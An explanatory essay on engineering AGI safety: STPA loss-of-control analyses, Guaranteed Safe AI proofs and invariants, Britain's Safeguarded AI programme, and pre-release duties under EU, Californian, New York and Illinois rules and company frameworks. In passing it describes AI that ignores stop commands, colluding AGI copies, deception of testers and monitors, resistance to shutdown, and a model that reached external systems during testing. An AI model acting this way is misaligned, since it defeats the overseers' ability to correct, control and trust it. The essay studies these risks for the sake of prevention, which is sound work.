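Researchers have begun to apply STPA to AI. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, name extinction as one possible loss, along with economic collapse and authoritarian control. They studied a simple arrangement in which people control a process that contains an AI. In one loss scenario, the AI's goals differ from those its controllers assume, and it obeys a command to stop only when that doesn't interfere with its own goals. They think it could be especially hard to give commands at the right time and for the right length of time, because an AI may work much faster than the people controlling it.

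Barrett and colleagues see some precedent for controlling a system more capable than its controller. A chief executive controls a company of thousands of people who together know far more than any one person, some of whom may be deceptive. But Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that an AI may be much faster and able to deceive on a much larger scale. Employees can also report one another, whereas copies of the same AGI might all cooperate. The paper leaves open whether its approach would work for an AGI.

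Carlucci and colleagues analyse a narrower system, a generic AI company that uses coding agents internally. They list six losses and concentrate on two, the loss of proprietary information and the loss of human control over the company's code and computers. From the six losses they derive eight hazards, including the mismatch between safeguards and abilities in the table above. They say that if the constraint against this mismatch fails, the company must detect the mismatch, then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what the safeguards can handle.

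Extinction is not one of the two losses they focus on. They draw the boundary of the system around the company and treat loss of life as a loss to society, which lies outside that boundary. This keeps the analysis manageable, but a company could complete it without anyone examining how its AI might cause extinction. Leveson recommends analysing the wider system as well, which for an AGI would include governments, other developers and the suppliers of dangerous materials.

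Carlucci and colleagues found four duties with no named owner in public documents, including maintaining the policy on access and assessing catastrophic risk. The risk assessments correspond to a legal duty in California, so outsiders might expect to learn who does them. The public documents also name a controller who can expand a system's use, but none who can reduce it. Naming the owners publicly would take little effort and would let outsiders check that somebody has the authority to act.

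### Specifying what an AGI must not do

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI has urged people who work on AGI safety to adopt the practices of other engineers, including long, detailed specifications. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AGI safety, replied in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* that nobody could write such a specification for an AGI. Engineers know exactly what a sensor should measure, how often and how accurately. But if somebody asked an AGI to found and run a company as successful as Amazon, nobody could specify how to do that. In 1994 not even Jeff Bezos knew that Amazon would sell cloud computing. An AGI would be valuable largely because it could find things to do that its owners hadn't thought of.

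A reader answered with Leveson's theory, in which engineers need to specify only the outcomes they don't want and the states that could lead to them, rather than everything a system does. For example, if lightning would destroy a device, they can design it so that it is never outside during a thunderstorm.

This is a good answer to the first part of Byrnes's objection, but he also doubts that anyone can reliably engineer a prohibition. He argues that an AGI that follows the letter of its rules will find loopholes, however long the list is. If it follows the spirit of the rules, the single rule "Don't do bad things" would work as well as 300 pages. Nobody knows how to build an AGI that reliably does either.

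Leveson's method partly avoids this problem, because something other than the AGI can enforce a constraint. In her example, a controller keeps the machine safe by cutting the power. Similarly, an AGI's developer could physically disconnect it from a laboratory. Engineers might even prove mathematically that some of these controls work as specified. But an AGI might still persuade somebody to do the laboratory work for it. External controls are most useful for limiting what an AGI is connected to and least useful for limiting what it says.

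Byrnes still sees some value in engineering. Some of his former colleagues built a component for the Parker Solar Probe, which had to work the first time it entered the Sun's outer atmosphere. They succeeded because they understood the component well enough to predict how it would behave in conditions they couldn't fully reproduce on Earth. Byrnes thinks people will need a similarly deep understanding of an AGI before it can act freely in the world, and that a useful specification would probably describe its motives rather than its actions. He says nobody is close to having that understanding or such a specification.

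### Whether some systems should never be built

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable, or "normal", in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means that a system's parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned or expected, and tight coupling means that a change in one part affects others before operators can work out what is happening. Perrow concluded that people should not build such a system if an accident could be extremely serious.

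Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, call this conclusion too pessimistic. They agree with Perrow that backup devices add complexity and can themselves cause accidents. In 1966 a piece of metal installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But they say backups are the only engineering solution Perrow considers. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material, simplify a design or loosen the links between its parts. Air traffic controllers, for example, divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct mistakes.

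They add that people can prepare for an accident without predicting its cause, and like Hansson they give the example of a ship's lifeboats.

An AGI would probably have both of Perrow's features, since it could affect almost anything and act faster than people can follow. Developers could loosen the coupling by making the AGI wait before any action that people can't undo, or by keeping it out of systems that have to respond instantly. These measures would make the AGI less useful, and competitors might not adopt them. A lifeboat is harder to devise, because a refuge might not protect people from an AGI that was looking for them.

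Dulac and colleagues accept that some risk may remain, and that engineers alone can't decide how much is acceptable. Accepting some risk is a weaker answer to Perrow when the possible accident is extinction. Leveson writes that the surest way to prevent a nuclear bomb from going off by accident is not to build it. Barrett and colleagues suggest that modelling a planned AI system could be worthwhile even if it showed only that nobody could control the system, because the designers would then know not to build it. An STPA analysis can therefore support Perrow's conclusion about a particular AGI without assuming it holds for every AGI.

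### An AGI goal based on constraints

A safety goal based on Leveson's theory might read: "The AGI must never enter a listed hazardous state. For each state, a named person or device must be able to detect that the AGI is approaching it and intervene in time."

Before deployment, inspectors could check that every constraint has a controller with the authority to act and the information it needs. They could also time each step from the first warning to the final action, as in the example of the ten-minute escape. The time available for those steps would be harder to determine, because it depends on how quickly the AGI could act.

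These checks would need repeating. Leveson asks analysts to consider how controls might weaken over time and recommends auditing the assumptions behind them. A new version of an AGI could suddenly make its safeguards inadequate.

Inspectors could not confirm that the list of hazards is complete. Barrett and colleagues know of no hazard analysis method, including STPA, that guarantees a complete list. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal way to write loss scenarios, partly to help reviewers find gaps, but writing scenarios more formally can't identify hazards that nobody has thought of. Results also depend on who does the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues expect that other analysts would plausibly find a different set of hazards in the same documents, and say that the method still relies on analysts' judgements but lets others inspect them.

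A developer could use these differences to estimate how many hazards have not been found. Suppose two teams work separately. The first finds 20 hazards and the second finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards. If it also found about half of all hazards, the total is about 30. Together the teams found 25, so about five have not been found. Biologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

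The true number is probably higher, because some hazards are harder for everyone to spot than others. Two teams that produced identical lists might have found every hazard, or they might have missed the same ones.

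## Mathematical proof of safety: the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

Some researchers want developers to prove that an AGI will behave safely before they deploy it, because a formal proof can cover cases that nobody has tested. The best-known version of this idea is in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose 17 authors include Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio.

A guaranteed safe AI system comes with a quantitative guarantee, which depends on three parts:

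- The **world model** describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- The **safety specification** states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- The **verifier** shows that the AI satisfies the specification if the world model is right. It produces either a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

Guaranteed Safe AI is a way to verify safety under more than one definition. The specification could be a list of forbidden acts or a maximum level of risk, which Dalrymple and colleagues think society should ideally choose by collective deliberation.

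"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades the proposal's three parts by how much safety each would provide if it worked. Each part has its own scale, so level 3 on one doesn't correspond to level 3 on another.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
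| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against scientists' models | Ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten rules for a few simple properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Simplified models with a proof that they respect the laws of physics | Logic that relies on neural networks to recognise human concepts | Automated attacks that adapt to the system's responses |
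| 5 | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world | AI-written parts that people have audited | Attacks that also use the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Handwritten rules for comprehensive properties | A search that would cover every input if it ran for ever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on how much remains unchecked |
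| 9 | | | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

Only levels 8 to 10 of the verifier give strong guarantees, and the usual tests of AI models fall well below them. A single system can mix levels. For example, its designers might model a sensor at level 5, but nobody can model society that rigorously.

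### How a proof can cover unlimited time

In computer science, a "safety property" is a requirement that something bad never happens, where any violation shows up after finitely many steps. "The lift never moves with its doors open" is a safety property because any violation happens at a definite moment. "The lift eventually arrives" is instead a liveness property, because however long someone has waited, the lift may still come.

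Dalrymple and colleagues use "safety" more broadly, but human survival is a safety property even in the strict sense, because extinction would happen at a definite time. A limit on the probability of extinction is not a safety property in the strict sense, because no single history can violate it.

To prove a safety property, engineers often look for an invariant, which is a set of states that meets three conditions:

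1. The system starts in the set.
2. From any state in the set, every possible next step leads to another state in the set.
3. The set contains no bad state.

If all three hold, the system starts in the set and each step keeps it there, so it stays there for ever. Designers can know this without watching the system run. Undecidability doesn't prevent such a proof, because designers can choose a system for which they can find an invariant.

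Suppose a tank can hold 100 litres of cooling water and must never run dry or overflow. It starts with 50 litres, and people draw between 0 and 5 litres a minute. Once a minute, a controller reads the level. If it is below 50 litres, the controller opens a valve that adds 8 litres over the next minute. Otherwise, the valve stays shut.

The range from 45 to 58 litres is an invariant:

- The tank starts at 50 litres, which is in the range.
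- If the level is between 45 and 50, the valve opens and the tank gains between 3 and 8 litres, so the next reading is between 48 and 58.
- If the level is between 50 and 58, the valve stays shut and the tank loses at most 5 litres, so the next reading is between 45 and 58.
- The range excludes both an empty tank and a full one.

Every reading will therefore be in this range, and the level can't change enough between readings to empty the tank or make it overflow.

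### A leak that the model omits

Suppose the tank leaks 4 litres a minute without the engineers knowing, and people are drawing the full 5 litres. In the first minute the level falls from 50 to 41. The valve then stays open, but it adds only 8 litres a minute while 9 flow out. The tank runs dry 41 minutes later. Every step of the proof was correct, but the proof assumed that water left the tank only when people drew it.

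Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

The engineers could have allowed for a leak without knowing whether there was one. If they assume that up to 3 litres a minute may leak out, the range from 42 to 58 litres is still an invariant. A model that includes everything that can happen, and possibly more, is called a sound over-approximation. If they allowed for a leak of up to 4 litres a minute, there would be no proof, and they would learn that they needed a bigger valve.

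Dalrymple and colleagues also want to monitor the system in use and switch to a backup if observations contradict the model. In the original tank, a fall of 9 litres in the first minute would have shown that the model was wrong, with 41 minutes to spare, but an AGI might leave people much less time.

They give a simple formula for the effect of model errors. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system with a proof of safety will meet its specification for n steps with a probability of at least

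(1 − ε)^n

If ε is one in a million and the system takes one step a second, the guaranteed chance of staying safe is about 92% for a day, 55% for a week and practically zero for a year. The true chance may be much higher, because many model errors do no harm, but the proof no longer shows this. One remedy is to deploy the AI for a limited time, then shut it down unless somebody verifies it again.

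### Writing “humanity does not go extinct” as a specification

Let H(t) be the number of people alive at time t. The obvious specification is

H(t) ≥ 1 for every future time t

A rule against causing human extinction takes one line to write, but a single survivor would satisfy it. Somebody also has to define "person" precisely enough for a computer to count people, and decide whether genetically altered descendants qualify.

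A more serious problem is that no AGI could be proved to meet it, because an asteroid might kill everyone whatever the AGI did. The specification therefore has to compare two futures. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), describes specifications that limit the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. For extinction within a year, using Russell's higher figure, this would be

P(extinction if the AGI runs) − P(extinction if it does not) ≤ 1/100,000,000

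As with Soares's limit, a developer who exaggerates the danger from rivals could get almost any system past this test.

To calculate the two probabilities, the world model would need to cover diseases, food, weapons, the climate, other AI systems, any successors the AGI might build, and people. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that an accurate model of human behaviour would itself be an AGI, so they suggest listing everything a person might do and requiring the proof to hold in every case. But if the list includes an operator who builds whatever the AGI describes, the proof will fail for any AGI that can describe a lethal virus to an operator with a laboratory. If the list leaves that operator out, the world model may have the same fault as the model of the tank.

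An invariant would also be hard to find. It would have to exclude every state from which extinction could follow, so somebody would have to identify every point of no return in advance. "People are alive" is not an invariant, because everyone might still be alive after a lethal virus had spread too far to stop.

### Narrower limits and the argument they need

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) sets aside "don't drive humanity extinct" as too complex for now and recommends starting with easier specifications, such as a computer that nobody can get into without valid credentials. Dalrymple and colleagues add DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that stop working after a set time or outside a set area. Engineers can hope to prove that such specifications are met because each concerns a device whose design people control.

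But a proof that an AGI never sends a forbidden order to a DNA synthesiser doesn't show that people will survive. Showing that also requires an argument that an AGI which stays within all the limits can't cause extinction some other way.

David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, hopes that such limits exist. He calls this the Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis. *Safety first* quotes his analogy with music. Someone who knows nothing about music can still protect people's hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. Similarly, it might be possible to prevent extinction without defining everything people value. His leading idea is that an AGI should not cross certain boundaries, such as the one between a person's body and the outside world. He thinks this could prevent deaths from violence and pandemics, although the AGI probably couldn't cure cancer, because cancer develops inside the boundary.

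The analogy also shows what could go wrong. An 80-decibel limit works for a stereo, but a system that can act in other ways might obey the limit and still damage people's hearing with a drug. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this danger, an example of Goodhart's law, in which a measure that normally tracks harm may stop doing so once a powerful system optimises against it. *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* includes the objection that no finite set of rules would ensure humanity's survival. Davidad is optimistic about finding limits that work for a few weeks while people look for something better, but considers it risky to rely on them for decades.

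A developer could defend the second argument with an STPA analysis or a team of critics, but could not yet prove it.

### Whether proof is the only path

Tegmark and Omohundro go further than Dalrymple and colleagues, arguing that proof is the only path to an AGI that people can be sure of controlling. They want hardware that runs only "proof-carrying code", software that comes with a proof that it meets its specification. AI could write the code and the proof, but people would have to write the program that checks the proof. One such checker is only 300 lines long.

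Tegmark and Omohundro base part of their argument on Gödel's completeness theorem. Under this theorem, any statement that is true in every situation that fits a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They apply it to computers, which have finitely many states, and conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful enough AGI may well find.

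This is correct for a computer whose design the axioms fully describe. In principle, somebody could prove a true property of the computer by checking every state it can reach. But the check might take longer than the age of the universe, so a property can be true even though nobody will ever prove it.

Outside the computer, a proof may be missing only because the axioms leave something out. If the description of the tank set no limit on how much water people draw, nobody could prove that the tank won't run dry, even if its users never draw more than 5 litres a minute. The theorem gives a reason to distrust systems without proofs, but it doesn't show that every such system has a flaw an AGI could exploit.

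Their practical argument is better. An AGI might behave well in tests to deceive its developers, but it can't prove a false theorem, so people can use its proofs without trusting it. The AGI could still mislead them about whether the theorem establishes what they need.

The plan would also require a different kind of AI. Tegmark and Omohundro expect most of the powerful systems people deploy under it will not be neural networks, which are too messy to verify. Other AI systems would extract what a network had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. They admit that an AI might have to be an AGI before it could do this with its own knowledge, and that by then it could be too late.

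### Critics and defenders

Nora Ammann, another author of the 2024 paper, answers its critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She names the critiques by Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the most substantial.

Dickson argued that most advocates expect proofs to guarantee a failure rate of zero in the physical world. Agustín Martínez Suñé, a formal-verification researcher, replied that the specification can include probabilities, so the guarantee may be a limit on risk. Martínez Suñé's reply is a fair reading of Dalrymple and colleagues. Dickson's description fits Tegmark and Omohundro better, since they want to make harmful acts provably impossible.

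Hatfield-Dodds objects that the models are out of reach. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says one of the proposals would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Steve Omohundro replied that a biosafety board could draw up a list of safe DNA sequences, and a "gatekeeper" program would stop the synthesis machine from making anything else, so nobody needs a program that can identify dangerous sequences.

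Engineers may well be able to prove that such a gatekeeper works, but that is less ambitious than either paper's proposal. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote of designs that were "provably safe for humans", and Dalrymple and colleagues described an AI that would verify the risk of any given sequence. With a list, the board still makes the biological judgement and can get it wrong, and researchers can't make a new sequence until the board approves it.

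Ammann mainly replies that a world model doesn't need to be exact. It can set an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting the temperature itself, just as the model of the tank allowed for a leak of unknown size. Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that this is feasible for the problems that matter. He worries that a model cautious enough to be sound would be useless, because it would rule out too little to prove anything. He also thinks that monitoring for surprises would be pointless if developers really had a guarantee. That second objection is weaker, because the guarantee holds only while the model is right, and people would use monitoring to find out when it isn't.

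Dalrymple and colleagues offer two further replies to the charge that the world is too complex to model. The first is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, and regulators and the public can then challenge those assumptions. The second is that if an AI can plan reliably enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But a verifier needs a model that covers every plan, while an attacker only needs one good enough for a single plan to work.

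The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI*, raised an earlier objection that a proof might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current physics is extremely accurate under ordinary conditions, and that a specification can require the system to stay within them. Missing facts about people and biology are a much bigger problem than missing physics.

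### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been trying out these ideas since mid-2024 in a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which davidad designed. ARIA originally set out to show that AI could do useful work in areas such as energy and medicine under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified gatekeepers.

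In April 2025, *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025) announced that nine teams would work on quantitative guarantees for AI in safety-critical uses. That autumn, davidad cancelled a competition to develop specialised AI for the programme. He explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025) that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved £18 million from that work to software tools for writing models and checking proofs.

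ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved its hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Ammann replaced davidad as director and wrote in May 2026 that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims include containing AI agents and protecting the code on millions of Android devices. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

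There is good evidence that verified software can resist attack. Ammann cites an earlier American military programme in which components such as seL4, the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attempts to break in, including on a crewed helicopter. Success in the British projects would make it harder for an AGI to escape through a software bug, but it would not show that the AGI's answers were safe to act on.

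### What cheaper proofs change

Tegmark and Omohundro's optimism that AI could automate proof was justified. Their best evidence in 2023 was a system that had proved 82.6% of a library of theorems that people had already proved. In 2026, AI systems proved major theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and computers checked the proofs.

If proofs took little work to produce, AGI developers could use more detailed or more cautious models. They could also prove their claims again after every update, whereas a record of safe operation has to start again with each new version.

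But mathematicians already agreed on what those theorems said, while nobody has written down a theorem for AGI that would mean "people will survive". Ammann expects that as proving gets easier, trust will depend more and more on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check carefully. A computer can check every line of the proof about the tank without detecting the leak. Ammann also says that showing an outsider that a proof is about the system in question remains an unsolved problem.

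AI may also help with these tasks, for example by suggesting cases that a specification misses. People would then have to judge whether the suggestions were complete, which a proof checker can't do.

### What a developer could prove before switching on

A safety goal based on this proposal might read: "An AGI may affect the outside world only through a gatekeeper, which blocks every action without a machine-checked proof that the action stays within published limits. The proof must rely on a published model of the world, and the AGI must lose its access as soon as observations contradict that model."

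Before deployment, a developer could publish the limits, the model and the proof that the gatekeeper enforces the limits. Inspectors could rerun the proof checker and examine whether the hardware matches its design. For actions such as running a program or ordering DNA, this proof would be stronger evidence of safety than any number of tests. The approach would work much less well for advice, because no one knows how to state formally what makes text safe to read.

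The developer could not prove that the model leaves nothing out, or that the limits are enough to prevent extinction. In Ord and colleagues' formula for flawed arguments, a proof can reduce the risk to zero if the model is correct, but the chance that the model is wrong has to be estimated from other evidence.

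## What AI laws and company safety frameworks require before release

The main European and American rules for the most advanced AI models mostly require developers to write and follow their own safety policies. None of these rules requires a proof of safety or sets a maximum probability of catastrophe.

| Rules | What a developer must do | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Keep risk acceptable by criteria the developer chooses | The European Commission's AI Office |
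| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety plan and follow it | The state's Attorney General, who can sue |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same, in more detail | A new state office and the Attorney General |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The same, with a yearly audit | A private auditor and the Attorney General |

### Europe's acceptable-risk rule

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic" risks of their most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, and following it does not prove that a company has obeyed the Act.

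The Code's safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, describes a process similar to the loop in Guide 51. A company estimates each risk and keeps adding safeguards until it judges the risks acceptable. It may keep developing, selling or using the model only if they are acceptable, so the rule also covers use inside the company.

The company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. For the main risks, including loss of control, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, such as "the model can copy itself to another computer without help". It must also leave a safety margin to allow for problems such as tests that may underestimate the model's abilities, and explain why its criteria keep the risk acceptable.

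The Code allows estimates in words, such as "probability: unlikely" combined with "impact: high". Suppose two companies both rate extinction as unlikely and accept the risk, but one means 1 in 10 and the other 1 in 10,000. An official reading their reports could not tell that the first had accepted a thousand times as much risk.

Before release, the company sends the AI Office a report that justifies its decision and describes the conditions that would invalidate the justification. The Office can challenge weak criteria, but the Code doesn't require the Office's approval before release. The Code also lists "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" among possible safeguards. These could include the proofs that Dalrymple and colleagues want, but no company has to provide them.

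### California's published plan

SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Its full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of three things:

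- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

California's threshold for catastrophic risk and Britain's limit for major industrial sites both start at about 50 deaths, but only Britain's includes a frequency, which is once in 5,000 years. California's law requires a developer to have a plan for managing catastrophic risk but doesn't forbid the developer to take it.

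Extinction and an accident that killed 51 people would both meet the definition, and the law treats them alike. The words "single incident" probably exclude the slow accumulation of disruptions that Kasirzadeh describes. The definition also excludes lawful federal government activity, so it might not cover a disaster that began with a lawful military use of AI.

The plan must describe how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and manages risks from using its models internally. A developer that breaks its own plan faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company required to have a plan.

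A developer can also change the plan. Suppose it has promised not to release a model that resists shutdown in more than 1 in 1,000 trials, and a new model resists in 1 in 500. Releasing the model would break the plan, but the developer could raise the limit to 1 in 100, release the model, and publish the new plan with a justification within 30 days. The law seems to allow this if the developer's statements are not misleading. Publicity might still deter the developer, since critics would see that the new limit was ten times higher.

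SB 53 may do more good through its reporting rules. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. This can include a case where a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, even if nobody gets hurt. Officials could therefore learn from near misses. The law also protects employees who work on these risks and report serious dangers.

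### New York's dropped ban and Illinois's auditors

New York's legislature originally went further. The version of the RAISE Act it passed in 2025, Senate Bill 6953-B, prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This was an acceptable-risk rule, but it set no numerical limit, and a court might have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant.

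The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced that text with one much closer to California's. The new text uses the same definition of catastrophic risk and contains no ban. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and repeated violations can cost up to $3 million each. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can also require developers to report more information.

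Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that it goes beyond the other two states' laws by requiring an independent audit every year. The audits start in 2028. The law's maximum penalties are the same as New York's, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

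The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, sets sensible conditions for the auditor. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, the developer can't make payment depend on the result, and the auditor must be able to read unredacted documents. But the auditor checks only whether the developer has complied with the law and followed its plan (verification, in engineering terms). The auditor doesn't have to judge whether the plan is strict enough (validation), so a developer with a lax plan could pass every year.

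### Capability thresholds

These laws draw heavily on the companies' own safety frameworks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, 11 other companies followed, and the frameworks became a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU.

Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, where a test result triggers safeguards. For example, a developer might decide that a model is dangerous if it helps novices complete half the steps of making a lethal virus in a supervised exercise. If a new model helps them complete 60%, the developer adds a filter that blocks 99% of harmful requests in tests.

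The developer can show all this before release without stating the probability of a catastrophe. If 100 people a year ask for such help, the filter lets one through on average, and if 10,000 ask, it lets through 100. The risk can therefore differ a hundredfold with the same threshold and filter.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, sets a precise threshold for AI that automates AI research, but its safety requirement is imprecise. A model reaches this threshold, one of several in the policy, if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI research by AI plausibly doubles the pace of progress. If AI normally became 9 times better in a year by Anthropic's measure, doubling the pace would make it 81 times better in a year, because two years of progress would fit into one.

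At that point, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a "strong argument" that its models have no dangerous goals or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Anthropic doesn't say how unlikely. It warns that AI systems might by then be doing much of the research behind the risk assessment, and might have manipulated the evidence.

Even this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it if other developers don't. Under its earlier policy, Anthropic committed to reducing the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused, careless ones would set the pace and the world might become less safe. This argument resembles Soares's reasoning about a deadly AGI that somebody else will otherwise build, and it has the same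 weakness, because every developer can consider itself the careful one.

GovAI thinks it is better to be honest about such constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow. That is fair, but it leaves outsiders with less to hold Anthropic to. Anthropic now publishes risk reports that discuss whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. It has authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews of these reports and approve the reviewers.

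The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main levels of capability. It requires OpenAI to have "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks before deploying a model that reaches "High", and to have safeguards during development too for a model that reaches "Critical". An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the process. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch objects that the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

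In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU Code. OpenAI still bases its decisions on the Preparedness Framework, which may define catastrophic risk differently from the laws.

In 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that a model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal testing. In August OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of this type, tightened its controls and began preparing another version of the framework. It took these steps only after the model had got out of its test environment, so a rule that applied only to public release would have come too late.

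Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, when a model reaches a "critical capability level", the company prepares a safety case, which one of its own governance bodies must find adequate before general release. This is closer to established engineering practice than a list of safeguards alone, but the company is still judging its own argument, without a stated maximum risk.

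### Standards for how a model behaves

A company can also refuse to release a model because of how it behaves, regardless of its capabilities. For example, a developer might shelve a new model and announce only that it deceived testers more often than the company's internal standard allows.

Outsiders would learn what kind of standard the developer applied and roughly how the model failed, but not how much deception the standard allows, how many tests the model took, how far it fell short, or whether anyone outside the company could have overruled the decision. Failing a limit of deception in 1% of trials would mean something very different from failing a limit of 1 in 100,000.

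If a developer withheld a model for failing an internal standard, that would show the standard can stop a commercially valuable release, but outsiders would learn little about the models that pass. If the developer released a successor two months later, they would need the pass mark and both models' results to tell how much safer it was. Had the developer released the first model anyway, SB 53 could penalise it for ignoring the standard only if the standard was part of its published plan.

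### How the frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scores the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives each company a score on every criterion, with quotations and reasons.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best competitor on each criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could close much of the gap by doing what others already do.

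All 12 companies scored below 25% on risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company will accept, which was a particularly poor result. Stelling and colleagues wanted companies to state this limit as a probability and a severity, so that outsiders could see when a company weakened it. The companies' thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most companies also scored near zero on looking for unknown risks, and their measures against loss of control were mostly plans for research.

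Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves judgement and that they scored what companies had written, which may differ from what the companies do. They did the study while at SaferAI and based their criteria on work led by one of them, Siméon Campos, so a different group might have chosen different criteria. Anthropic has also since replaced the policy they scored. But the finding about risk tolerance hardly depends on the scoring, because anyone can check whether the documents state a maximum probability.

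### Should regulators demand a number?

Khlaaf and West argue that AI governance has abandoned safety goals that other industries established long ago. They don't accept competition with China as an excuse for having no limits, because American engineers developed limits for nuclear power during the Cold War. They also argue that AI companies have taken over a decision that belongs to the public, and have kept engineering terms such as "safety case" while stripping them of their meaning. Khlaaf and West call this "safety revisionism".

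Khlaaf and West's criticism fits the laws well. Legislators in three states defined how many casualties make a catastrophe but let developers decide how much risk of one to take. The criticism also applies to Anthropic's argument about careless competitors. However, Anthropic wants countries to harmonise their standards of evidence and third parties to decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. That would take the final decision away from the companies, as Khlaaf and West want.

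Khlaaf and West are less convincing when they blame talk of "existential" risk for weakening safety limits. Some companies may use such talk to weaken limits, but anyone who takes extinction seriously has reason to want a stricter limit than other industries have, as Russell does. Khlaaf and West mainly discuss military systems. Most of the nuclear limits they admire protect individuals, so those limits would be too lenient for extinction if regulators copied them unchanged.

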